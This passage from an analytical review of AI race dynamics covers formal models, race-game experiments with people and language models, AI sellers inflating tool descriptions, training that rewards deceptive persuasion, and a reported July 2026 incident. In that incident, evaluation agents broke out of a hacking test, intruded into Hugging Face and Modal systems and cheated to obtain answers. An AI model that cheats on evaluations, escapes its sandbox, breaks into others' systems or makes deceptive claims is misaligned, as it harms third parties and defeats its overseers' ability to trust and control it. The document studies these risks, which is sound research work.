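Developers might hurry even without a contest, because they are impatient for profits or because others bear part of the risk. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate these motives. The paper models three developers during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses the best human experts in every field. Each developer decides what share of its computing power to use for capability research. The first to finish is most likely to win a commercial prize,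 but a catastrophe at any developer ruins all three.

Gan takes the main numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, in which a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. The contest is just strong enough to make developers spend half their computing power on capability research, the share Gan assumes for a full-speed takeoff. At that strength, a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

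Gan calculates how much another month of delay must reduce the total hazard for a developer to accept it. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for everyone, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points is enough to make up for receiving profits a month later. A racing developer requires a reduction of 8.3 percentage points. Of this, 0.25 is again for the later profits, 0.5 arises because each developer counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed creates, and the remaining 7.5 comes from the contest between developers.

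The table shows what happens without one or both of these forces. The paper reports the risks and most of the durations, but the 37-month figure follows from its formula.

| | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | 18 months | 75% |
| No contest | 55 months | 12% |
| Each developer counts all the hazard it creates | 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule (neither force) | 69 months | 6% |

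A common rule adds 51 months. Removing the contest accounts for 37 of those months (73%) if it is removed first and 32 (63%) if it is removed second. The order matters more for the contest's share of the extra risk, which is 91% if the contest is removed first and 39% if it is removed second. Those shares fall to 69% and 20% if a full-speed takeoff carries a 25% risk instead of 75%.

However, Gan infers the contest's contribution by assuming how fast developers race and how dangerous that is, then attributing to the contest whatever impatience and shared risk can't explain. The less dangerous the takeoff, the smaller that contribution. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, impatience and shared risk alone would make developers go at least that fast. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%, low enough that developers who believed those figures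 could race at full speed without any prize for coming first. But the estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff and might be higher if they did.

This formal model also awards the prize for arriving early, not for displays. Displays would speed up the race only if they decided who won the prize, or if they helped a developer raise money for more computing power, the amount of which the model takes as given. Gan does show that if every developer shared its research findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Developers could still compete for a lead if they displayed their results but hid their methods.

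A developer that slows down alone achieves far less than a common rule does. If one of the three developers slows to the pace the rule would set, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%.

### Warnings that rivals don't believe

Fudenberg and Koh's two formal models and Gan's model all assume that developers agree on the danger. But a developer that discovers a new danger has to convince its rivals, who may suspect it of trying to slow them down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* describes two developers that each have a private way of detecting danger and choose whether to share what they find. Because they fear losing their position, they demand very strong evidence before acting, so even a compelling warning may not lead them to act together.

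Selective sharing makes this worse. Suppose a new technique has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and Aster runs several tests of it. If the technique is dangerous, at least one test is sure to look alarming. If it is safe, there is still a 50% chance that one looks alarming by luck. Aster shares only alarming results. When Birch receives one, it should put the chance of danger at only one in three, because false alarms (half of 80%, or 40%) are twice as likely as true ones (20%). Birch may well continue, although Aster has seen all the tests and may know that the danger is real.

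According to the same formal model, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself. This is a problem for the leading developer, which will probably be the first to encounter a new danger, when its rivals are least able to check the evidence.

A publicly visible accident would avoid the problem of trust, but it might not slow the race either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that if the winner takes nearly everything, a limited disaster leaves the pressure to win first almost unchanged and can even increase it. In that analysis, the disaster helps only if it leads governments to change the payoffs, for example by making developers liable for harm.

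### What a display tells a rival

Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing a rival's ability can make a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh found that hiding it makes restraint harder. Both can be true because developers use the knowledge differently in the two models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety levels once. Knowing that a rival is close tells a team how much safety it must give up to win, and neither team can later respond to the other's restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers keep watching each other. A rival's ability also shows them whether the rival has stopped or kept to the slower pace, and a developer that expects to be caught has less reason to cheat.

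A display mostly supplies information of the first kind. It shows that a developer has at least a certain capability, but not that it has stopped or has nothing better in reserve. Anthropic's competitors learned from Alpöge's proof that the company had a remarkable unreleased AI model, but not whether it was speeding up or slowing down. Silence is ambiguous too, since a developer that has stopped looks the same from outside as one working in secret.

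Displays can still help a little with restraint if they come before release. OpenAI's olympiad result in 2025, for example, shortened the time an unreleased ability stayed hidden. If no developer could resist the rewards for display, silence would be good evidence that a developer had nothing new, as thezvi assumed. But a developer secretly breaking an agreement to slow down would have an unusually strong reason to keep quiet, and it could use a hidden system to speed up its own research. Regular reports from outside evaluators would be better evidence of restraint, because the developer couldn't choose when they were made or what they left out.

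### When the race stops

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a one-off race, when abilities are public, the winner takes full precautions if its lead in ability is at least as large as the enmity between the teams. A smaller lead brings some risk of disaster, which approaches certainty as the lead approaches zero.

When developers can watch each other, as in *Racing to Ruin*, they stop advancing capability if the hazard eventually exceeds the profit from another step, including profit taken from the rival. Each must also find out soon enough when the other stops, and think it likely enough that the other will respond in kind. Pacing, or keeping capability level with safety research, is possible if the hazard of outrunning that research is greater than the growth both developers give up. It also requires that developers can't hide their progress for too long, unless the hazard is large enough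 to make even a lone leader slow down. Rewards for displays of capability raise the level at which developers stop if the rewards make being ahead more profitable. The rewards remove the limit only if that profit keeps up with the hazard.

All of these conditions depend on how large developers believe the hazard is, and on their own losses rather than the public's. In the example where both stop at 20, developers that thought the hazard was half as large would stop at 40. Both might continue to 40 even if only Birch believed the lower figure. Birch would carry on past 20, and the danger would continue whether or not Aster stopped. Aster would then lose profit by stopping and gain no safety, so it would follow Birch to 40.

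## Experiments in which people and language models play a race

Formal models of AI races predict that developers slow down or stop if they believe the danger is great enough. An experiment can test whether people do this by varying the danger while keeping the rest of the race the same.

### A race with Safe and Unsafe moves

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired up online participants and put each in charge of an imaginary technology company. In every round, both players choose at the same time between Safe development, which takes their company one step forward, and Unsafe development, which takes it 1.5 steps. A player also earns points in each round:

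| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player plays Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasts at least five rounds. It has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasts nine rounds on average and nobody knows which round will be the last. The player who is further ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2. If the players are level, they get 50 points each.

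The winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of the winner's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. If the maximum is 60%, a winner who played Unsafe in three rounds out of nine has a 20% chance of losing everything. After a tie, both players run this risk. A player who loses the race runs no risk of a setback, however many Unsafe moves they made.

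The table shows what a player can expect to earn in a nine-round race.

| Player's moves | Rival's moves | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Unsafe once, otherwise Safe | Always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
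| Safe once, then Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 17 | 17 | 17 |

Always playing Safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels, because a single Unsafe move is enough to beat a Safe rival by half a step and carries little risk. If players could only be always Safe or always Unsafe, two Safe players would have no reason to change at a maximum risk of 60% or 90%. Among the four simple strategies that Fernández Domingos and Han compared, the only equilibrium at 90% is for both players to start Safe and then copy each other's last move, which keeps both of them Safe throughout. A player who uses this strategy against an always Unsafe rival finishes half a step behind but keeps 17 points, while the rival wins the race and will probably lose everything.

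### What people did

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's attitude to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, to influence how often they played Unsafe. The results supported neither hypothesis. In the main analysis of 172 pairs, people played Unsafe about 56% of the time after the first round, at both risk levels. Their choices in the gambling task did not predict their choices in the race.

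People in the 10% group played Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more than people in the other two groups in a simple comparison. However, this group was added months later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference is no longer significant after adjustment for nationality and other characteristics.

Even if the difference is real, people responded to the danger much less than theory predicts. Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model of the game, in which players tend to copy strategies that earn more. With its main settings, the model predicts Unsafe play 99% of the time at the lowest maximum risk, 98% at the middle one and 2% at the highest. The version that best fits the data assumes that earnings only weakly influence which strategies spread. The formal models of AI races assume that developers weigh the danger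 against the profit from another step, and these players did not do so precisely.

The data supported neither hypothesis, so the researchers looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people tended to play Unsafe after their rival had done so. In the fullest version of the analysis, the coefficient for the rival's last move is 0.607, so a rival's Unsafe move multiplies the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8 if the player has just played Safe. A player who would otherwise be equally likely to choose either move would then play Unsafe about 65% of the time.

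The second pattern, which gave the paper its title, is that when both players have just played Safe, a player is more likely to play Unsafe when behind than when ahead. The coefficient for each step of a player's lead is −0.296, so someone who would play Unsafe half the time when level would do so about 57% of the time when one step behind and 43% when one step ahead. But after a player's own Unsafe move, a larger lead goes with slightly more Unsafe play.

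These findings deserve less weight than a successful prediction would. Someone who checks 20 patterns that don't exist will find, on average, one that passes the usual 5% test for statistical significance. The effect of position barely passes, at 4.8%, and it fails, at 11.3%, if the analysis leaves out each player's first move. In the type of regression the researchers had registered in advance, the effects of the rival's last move and of position both narrowly miss significance.

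The experiment also didn't assign rivals' moves at random. Suppose Aster likes playing Unsafe and ignores Birch, while Birch copies Aster. Birch's Unsafe moves will then often come just before Aster's, so Aster will seem to be copying Birch. The analysis adjusts for each player's first and most recent moves, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore describe their results as associations rather than causal effects.

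I would be even more cautious about the effect of falling behind, because the rules reward playing Unsafe once a player is sure to lose. Such a player cannot suffer a setback, and an Unsafe move earns them 1.4 more points than a Safe one whatever the rival does. A player who has given up should therefore play Unsafe in every remaining round. The experiment can't distinguish these players from those who fear losing and are trying to catch up.

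### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the game, each against a copy of itself. They also fitted a statistical model to each player's choices to find out which facts about the race best predicted their next move.

| Player | Unsafe moves in the first five rounds | Best predictor of the next move |
|---|---|---|
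| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Lead or deficit |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None stands out |
| People | 56% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | Between 73% and 83% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

The language models did not all follow the same policy, and players with similar averages could behave differently. GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe almost as often as people did, but it hardly responded to its rival's last move. People differed from each other much more than repeated runs of the same language model did.

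Claude Opus 5 almost always played Unsafe when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never did when it was high. This makes sense for two copies that act alike. If both always play Unsafe, each gets 61 points at the lowest risk, slightly more than the 59 each would get if both played Safe, but only 7 at the highest risk. A developer can't count on a competitor to act the same way it does, so these results don't show how Claude Opus 5 would treat an aggressive rival.

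Instructions to language models had a much larger effect than any Fernández Domingos and Han found in people. Pham and colleagues told some language models that their company's executive had a particular attitude to risk. Replacing the most cautious description with the boldest raised the share of Unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If companies let AI agents make such decisions, the agents' instructions could matter more than the structure of the race.

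Adding competitors had no consistent effect on how often the models played Unsafe. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16% of the time in races with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. The payments and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of players, so even a steady trend would have been hard to interpret.

Pham and colleagues separately tested whether a language model could follow the game, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that was not one of the seven. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% about how a move would change the state of the race and 17% about expected earnings. When given a card stating the immediate consequences of each move, the model chose Unsafe 61% of the time, up from 52%, though the margins of error overlap.

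The model's choices also changed with the wording. In one test, Pham and colleagues presented the same game through different stories and replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Six comparisons with a plain version of the game showed a difference in play when P stood for Safe, and none did when Q stood for Safe. The design didn't fully separate the effect of the letters from other differences between runs, but a player who understood the game would have had no reason to care about the letters. More capable language models may well understand the game. Until researchers check, a language model's Unsafe moves are weak evidence that it is willing to take risks, because they could also be mistakes.

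### Races for a patent

Older experiments leave out safety and measure how hard people compete when they are ahead, level or behind. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), 94 people played 470 races for a prize of 20. In each round, a player could buy nothing, one point of progress for 0.2 or two points for 0.8, and the first to reach 16 points won. If both players invested in a round, each gained an extra point, as if they had learned from each other.

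In theory, a player who is at least two points behind gives up, and the leader then continues at the cheaper pace. When the players are level, both should buy two points every round. The results roughly fit this pattern. Players bought about 1.7 points per round when they were level, 1.5 when they were ahead and 0.9 when they were behind. The last figure includes rounds in which players were only one point behind, when continuing to try is consistent with the theory. Players who started with a lead won about 95% of the time.

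This pattern supports the prediction that a display speeds up a race if it reveals a tie and slows it if it reveals a wide gap. Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2014) also used laboratory experiments in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*. According to Kassab and Xie, stronger competition in these experiments increased investment by companies that were level and reduced it by those that were behind.

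Unlike some other experiments, Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty*, found that leaders did not invest more than followers who were only a little behind, and that followers did not drop out as expected when the gap widened. Falling behind therefore probably does discourage followers, but less than it should in theory.

The cost of speed probably explains why the patent races seem to conflict with the finding that people take more risks when they fall behind. A patent racer who has lost hope saves money by stopping, whereas a player in the game of Fernández Domingos and Han earns more by playing Unsafe. Both can be sensible ways to give up. For AI developers, speed costs a great deal of money, as in a patent race, but skipping safety work saves some. A developer that fell behind could therefore slow down and cut safety at the same time.

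Competition also wasted money in Kassab and Xie's experiment. In theory, two players who start from zero keep 10.4 of the prize between them after costs, but could keep 16.8 by going more slowly. When one player starts well ahead, theory predicts no waste, because the other should stay out. The pairs in the experiment still wasted money in those races, though less than when they started level. This is consistent with the overspending researchers have found in other contests.

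An earlier experiment by Silipo (2005) let players choose to invest jointly. According to Kassab and Xie, players who started level were more likely to cooperate than those who didn't, but they stopped cooperating as they approached the finish. An agreement between AI developers could break down in the same way if the developers came to believe that a decisive breakthrough was near.

### Role-played AI races

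*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game in which teams act as governments and technology companies, such as China, the United States, Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn, the teams decide on policies and divide their research effort, and they can keep either secret. A facilitator decides what happens next, sometimes by rolling dice. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. At least 39 of them included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

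When all research was public, a race between the companies "almost always" developed. This is the closest any of these studies comes to a finding about displays, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't say how often companies raced when research was secret. A published breakthrough could also help several teams build the most advanced AI, so the companies may have raced because they had learned something useful, not because they wanted to match a rival's feat. A benchmark score or a computer-checked proof reveals much less that rivals could use.

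In quite a few games, the team in second place learned of the leader's progress through published research or spying, then sabotaged the leader to stop it from finishing. Teams agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly in only a few games, and at least one team usually broke the agreement in secret.

No team delayed the release of its most advanced AI because of safety concerns, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game. Real developers have sometimes been more careful, as when OpenAI held back a new model in September 2026. The game may encourage haste because teams often reached the most advanced level on the final turn, when waiting would have meant not winning. Fernández Domingos and Han avoided this problem by making it uncertain which round would be the last.

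The evidence consists of the recollections of three facilitators, who also designed the game, judged its outcomes and helped write the paper. They filled in their standard record for only 17 of the 43 games. The games are a good source of possibilities that a simpler experiment would miss, such as sabotage, but they can't show how likely they are.

### An experiment in which players choose what to show

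In the patent races and the Safe–Unsafe game, players don't choose whether to display their ability. They automatically see each other's progress, and the prize goes to whoever is actually ahead, so there is no audience to impress. In the Safe–Unsafe game, an Unsafe move also speeds up progress and adds risk by definition. The game can't show capability advancing faster while safety work continues, or displays growing while capability stays the same. The teams in *Intelligence Rising* could reveal or hide their research, but nobody assigned some games to be public and others secret for comparison.

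An experiment on displays of capability would need an audience and a separate budget for each activity. Each group of four could have two developers, an investor and a bystander. In each round, the developers divide their tokens among capability, safety and display. A developer's capability stays hidden unless it spends tokens to publish a score, and it can spend more to inflate that score. The investor then divides a fund between the two developers, giving them tokens for the next round. The investor earns more at the end if the developer it backed turns out to be more capable. If capability gets ahead of safety, a disaster may wipe out everyone's earnings, including the bystander's.

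The researchers would assign each group at random to one of three rules:

- The developers decide what to publish.
- The computer publishes everyone's true capability in every round.
- Nobody sees any score until the end.

Comparing the first rule with the third would show whether rewards for displays change how much developers spend on capability and safety. Comparing the first with the second would show whether it matters that developers can choose what to reveal and can exaggerate. Because the fund is fixed, extra spending on capability must come out of safety or display, so the experiment would also show where developers cut back.

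To test whether one display provokes another, experimenters could program the game to occasionally publish or withhold a developer's score by coin toss, and tell everyone beforehand that this might happen. Any average difference in the rival's next move between the two cases would then be an effect of the display, so experimenters could tell who is copying whom.

Half of the groups under each rule would have a fixed fund, and the other half would have a fund that grows with the highest published score. Runaway requires rewards that grow with the displays, so escalation should continue for longer in the groups with a growing fund. The experiment would need around 1,400 people if each of the six conditions had about as many groups as Fernández Domingos and Han had pairs at each risk level. The races would also have to be much longer than nine rounds, because the early stage of a runaway looks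 the same as an escalation that is about to level off.

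## AI systems that are rewarded for approval or scores

In the race experiments, language models played the role of developers. But AI systems are also rewarded directly when evaluators score their answers or users pick one system over another. If an inflated claim is rewarded more than an accurate one, AI systems could escalate their displays of capability without any developer deciding to exaggerate.

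This could happen through training. A developer has an AI model produce several answers, an evaluator scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose evaluators give 6 points to a correct answer that expresses some doubt and 7 to a wrong answer that sounds certain. Training on those scores makes the model sound more confident and become less accurate, even if nobody wanted that and the model doesn't intend to deceive.

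Users' choices could also reward displays of capability. Users, and increasingly AI agents acting for them, choose between systems partly by their advertised capabilities. Descriptions that attract users bring in business, and competitors copy them. Systems then compete with each other for users, whereas a model trained against a fixed test may have no rival.

### Training to please an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied the training route with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news, and were told to stay truthful. A model wrote two versions for each item. GPT-4o-mini then played twenty people with different life stories, who each commented on the two versions and chose one.

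El and Zou trained the model in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained it on the version the majority of the simulated audience preferred, together with the reasoning the model had written before it. In text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. Afterwards, they had the simulated audience compare the trained model's messages with the untrained model's, and they used GPT-4o to check both sets of messages for deception and other harms.

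El and Zou report that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The gains are in percentage points above an even split, while the harms are relative changes. The 6.3% figure therefore means the audience preferred the trained model's pitch 56.3% of the time. A rise in deception from 1 message in 100 to 2 in 100 would be reported as a 100% increase, although it is only one percentage point.

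| Task, AI model and training method | Wins against untrained version | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% | +5.7% |
| Sales, Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Elections, Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22.3% |
| Elections, Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
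| Social media, Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Social media, Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |

Only the social media pair comes from a single training run. The sales pair combines two training methods, and the elections pair combines two AI models.

The sales result is also very fragile, because the whole 14% increase comes from one of the three times GPT-4o graded the 1,024 test pitches. The other two times, it flagged 26 pitches before training and 26 after. The social media result for Qwen is much more robust, with disinformation in about 17 posts before training and 49 after. But Llama's posts became more accurate under the same training.

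Deception explains little of the trained models' success in sales. Llama's text-feedback training added deceptive claims to about 0.3% of its pitches. Even if each of those claims turned a certain loss into a win, they would account for only 0.3 of the 5.9 percentage points it gained. Most of the improvement must have come from better salesmanship, and deception may have been a by-product.

The simulated audience is another weakness, because its members saw only the messages and couldn't check a claim or regret a purchase. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and education instead of by life story, the trained models still won, but election disinformation did not increase on average. Real people preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. This confirms that the sales training made the pitches more persuasive, but it doesn't show that people reward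 deception once they can find out about it.

Each AI model also went through its training data only once and competed in the final test against its own untrained version. The experiment therefore shows that training for approval can increase deception, but not whether deception would keep growing as competitors responded to each other.

### Agents that choose by description

AI agents often choose among outside tools, such as weather services or email senders, by reading descriptions that the vendors wrote. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) offered agents two identical tools, but added a sentence to one tool's description saying that it was the most effective for its purpose and that agents should use it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 then used that tool correctly in 78% of cases and the other in 10%.

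Across ten AI models, tools with assertive descriptions beat tools with plain ones by 82% to 7%. This advantage largely disappeared when the rival description combined several kinds of promotion, and the assertive tools narrowly lost, 37% to 38%. Vendors therefore have a strong reason to start exaggerating and an equally strong reason to continue once others do.

Praise in a tool's description can lead an AI agent to choose it even when it can't do the job. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested this on two small OpenAI models. Uncheckable praise such as "world-class" raised a tool's share of choices by about 43 percentage points. When a tool's capacity was too small for the task, which the agent had to compare numbers to notice, praise raised the smaller model's choice of it from 16% to 51%. But neither model ever chose a tool that covered the wrong region or language, where the mismatch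 was obvious, however much praise its description contained.

### Nineteen rounds of rewriting

In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) let AI sellers respond to each other. They built markets of ten real tools that collect data from Amazon or Instagram. Each tool had an AI seller that wrote its description, and an AI buyer chose a tool for each of 360 questions by reading only the descriptions. After every round, the sellers saw all the descriptions and how often buyers had chosen each tool, and they could rewrite their own descriptions. The researchers told the sellers to get selected more often and did not mention honesty. The researchers had already run every tool on every question, so they knew which choices would have succeeded.

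Claims grew in all 20 markets over 19 rounds of rewriting, but by very different amounts. On Amazon, the vendors' original descriptions contained an average of 0.4 kinds of information that the tool usually failed to deliver. That average rose to 5.6 with sellers run by Gemini 3.8 Flash, and to between 0.9 and 1.6 with the other four models.

In 11 of the 16 markets without Gemini sellers, where the growth was milder, buyers succeeded more often at the end than at the start, probably because fuller descriptions helped them pick out good tools. In the Gemini markets, sellers copied each other until their descriptions looked alike, and buyers mostly took whichever tool came first in a shuffled list. Their success rate on Amazon fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% they would have got by choosing at random.

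One tool, a database of sellers' contact details, could answer none of the 360 questions. No buyer chose it while its Gemini agent described it accurately. In the fourth round the agent began to present it as a product-data tool, and buyers then chose it up to 53 times in a round. The agent twice returned to an accurate description, and each time buyers stopped choosing the tool until the agent exaggerated again. This is signal jamming, in which any sender that stops inflating its claims loses out, except that these buyers didn't correct for the inflation.

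The instructions made a large difference. Tang and colleagues reran the Amazon market with the Gemini sellers and changed only the sellers' objective. The table gives averages for rounds five to nine.

| Instruction to sellers | Claims per description that the seller's own evidence contradicts | Buyers' success |
|---|---|---|
| Get selected more often | 3.9 | 41% |
| The same, and claim only what the tool returns | 0.8 | 94% |
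| Your revenue depends entirely on being selected | 5.4 | 30% |

Claims escalated in these markets, but not in a runaway process. The researchers counted only 12 kinds of information, and a description could not exceed 300 characters, so the claims had to level off. The prize was also fixed at 360 choices per round. Bigger claims did not make buyers demand more, whereas they would in the version of Fisher's process where choosers learn from what they see. The markets also lacked two common checks on exaggeration, since buyers had no memory of earlier purchases and saw no reviews.

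Dishonesty could also grow if agents responded to it with more dishonesty. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, analysed 2,583 emails between AI agents that ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. They classed 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, mostly because of false factual claims. Receiving such an email multiplied the odds of a misaligned reply by 1.65, which would raise a 12% chance to about 18%.

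If that association is causal and every email gets one reply, each misaligned email leads to about 0.06 additional ones. Those lead to about 0.004 more, so the effect dies out quickly. An agent's business performance didn't predict how often it sent misaligned emails, which doesn't support the idea that more capable agents deceive more.

### Making exaggeration expensive

A bad tool can easily be given the same description as a good one, so descriptions alone can't distinguish them. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) states that honest descriptions can return only if an agent loses more by overclaiming than it gains. Suppose an agent gains 5 by winning a job it can't do and loses future business worth 10 if the customer catches it. If the chance of getting caught is 40%, the expected loss is only 4, so the agent still benefits from overclaiming. Once that chance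 passes 50%, the expected loss exceeds the gain.

Online marketplaces rarely know whether a seller's claims are true, but they do receive complaints. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a penalty based only on complaints. In their simulated market, AI merchants under competitive pressure fabricated product attributes in 63% to 80% of listings, depending on the AI model, despite instructions to be honest. An honesty instruction worked far better on the Gemini sellers in *Toolflation*, possibly because those sellers could check their claims against a real sample of their tool's output, while Yang and colleagues' merchants saw only some of their product's true attributes.

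The penalty lowers a seller's reputation, and with it the seller's sales, by

c × (1 + 3.6 × reputation) × (complaint rate − 7.5%)

where c sets the overall severity and reputation runs from 0 to 1. A seller whose complaint rate is below 7.5% pays nothing, because even honest sellers receive some mistaken complaints. At a complaint rate of 17.5%, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 0.46c and one with a reputation of 0.5 loses 0.28c. The penalty is heavier for trusted sellers because buyers scrutinize their claims less, so each lie produces fewer complaints.

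The merchants did not respond to this incentive as reliably as economic theory assumes. They fabricated much less when the penalty came with a short note reminding them to reconsider what might have reduced their sales. This note was sent only after their reputation had fallen. When lying did not affect their reputation, they kept fabricating.

### The break-in of July 2026

The most serious known case of AI systems pursuing a score involved no customers. OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026, that its agents had escaped from a hacking test. They broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and took control of an application running at the cloud company Modal. Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported that day in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* that the agents were trying to cheat on the evaluation. They looked for the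 answers on Hugging Face because they had correctly guessed that the answers were hosted there, according to Semafor's *OpenAI agent hacks another AI startup in security test* (2026).

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the fullest account of the incident. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the incident. Most of the agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but they believed that the grading program would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the further break-ins had no effect on their scores.

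The agents had separate tasks, but they shared discoveries on an improvised message board, divided up the work and waited for each other's signals. If their rewards had depended on beating each other, they would have had reason to hide what they found. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), based on an examination of the incident at OpenAI's premises, also describes a coordinated effort. Some agents refused to take part. OpenAI was running the tests to find out what its models could do and what safeguards they needed, so the agents weren't trying to impress the public.

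The incident does support the concern about training. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main AI model involved, and that the training then reinforced it. The escalation here was between a model and the people and programs that graded it. As models become more capable, they find more elaborate ways to earn a score without doing the task, and developers have to detect and block each one.

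After the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, training in which scores shape an AI model's behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. It also moved staff to security, safety and alignment. On August 26 its largest planned training run was still on hold, though some other research was slowly resuming. According to Axios, Sam Altman said the incident had forced the pause. At least for a time, the pursuit of a score therefore slowed capability research and brought more people into safety work, the opposite of what happens in a race. But this happened only after a break-in at another company. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet, but the company did not understand what this meant until July.

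### Can developers change the measure?

Harmful traits can spread if evaluators keep the AI systems that look best and looking good is only loosely related to being good. Eicher (2026) simulated this in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*. Each AI model has a set of beliefs, and each belief has a test score and a true value to the world. Models that score well contribute more to the next generation. A belief counts as deceptive if it scores well but does harm.

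When test scores and true value were unrelated, a quarter of beliefs were expected to be deceptive at the start, and selection raised that share to about 35%. The average true value ended near zero because selection favoured high-scoring beliefs, whether harmless or harmful. When scores matched true value perfectly, deceptive beliefs disappeared and the average value rose to 0.40. The final test scores were almost the same in both cases, so an evaluator who looked only at scores could not have told which population was better.

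Developers, unlike nature, can change what they select for. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for reporting that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely, not just for solving it. But in Eicher's simulations, deception fell significantly without a loss in test scores only when evaluators improved, the tests changed over time and new beliefs kept entering the population.

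This reply is strongest when one developer controls the training and wants an accurate measure. Even then, the developer has to notice that the measure is wrong, and OpenAI noticed too late. A developer may also hesitate to replace a measure that makes its product popular. If El and Zou's simulated audience had been paying customers, a company that corrected its AI model's deceptive posts might have lost some of their attention.

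In an open market, buyers choose the measure and each vendor writes its own agent's instructions. A vendor that gains from exaggeration has little reason to add the sentence about honesty that restrained the Gemini sellers. The marketplace is better placed to act. It could state each tool's limits in separate fields and keep sales language away from the agents that choose between tools, as Wang recommends. In the tests with numerical limits, this raised the smaller model's share of correct choices from 49% to 88%. The marketplace could also publish records of what each tool delivers, as Tang and colleagues suggest. But a vendor can replace the AI model behind a tool without changing the description, as Mittal points out, so the marketplace would have to keep checking for as long as it sold the tool.

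## Measurements of how developers use benchmarks

A developer launching an AI model describes its own product, as the sellers in *Toolflation* did, and benchmark scores make up much of the description. The developer decides which scores to publish and how hard to train for them. Researchers have recorded some of these decisions, which gives a rough idea of how much published scores overstate ability.

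### Which scores developers announce

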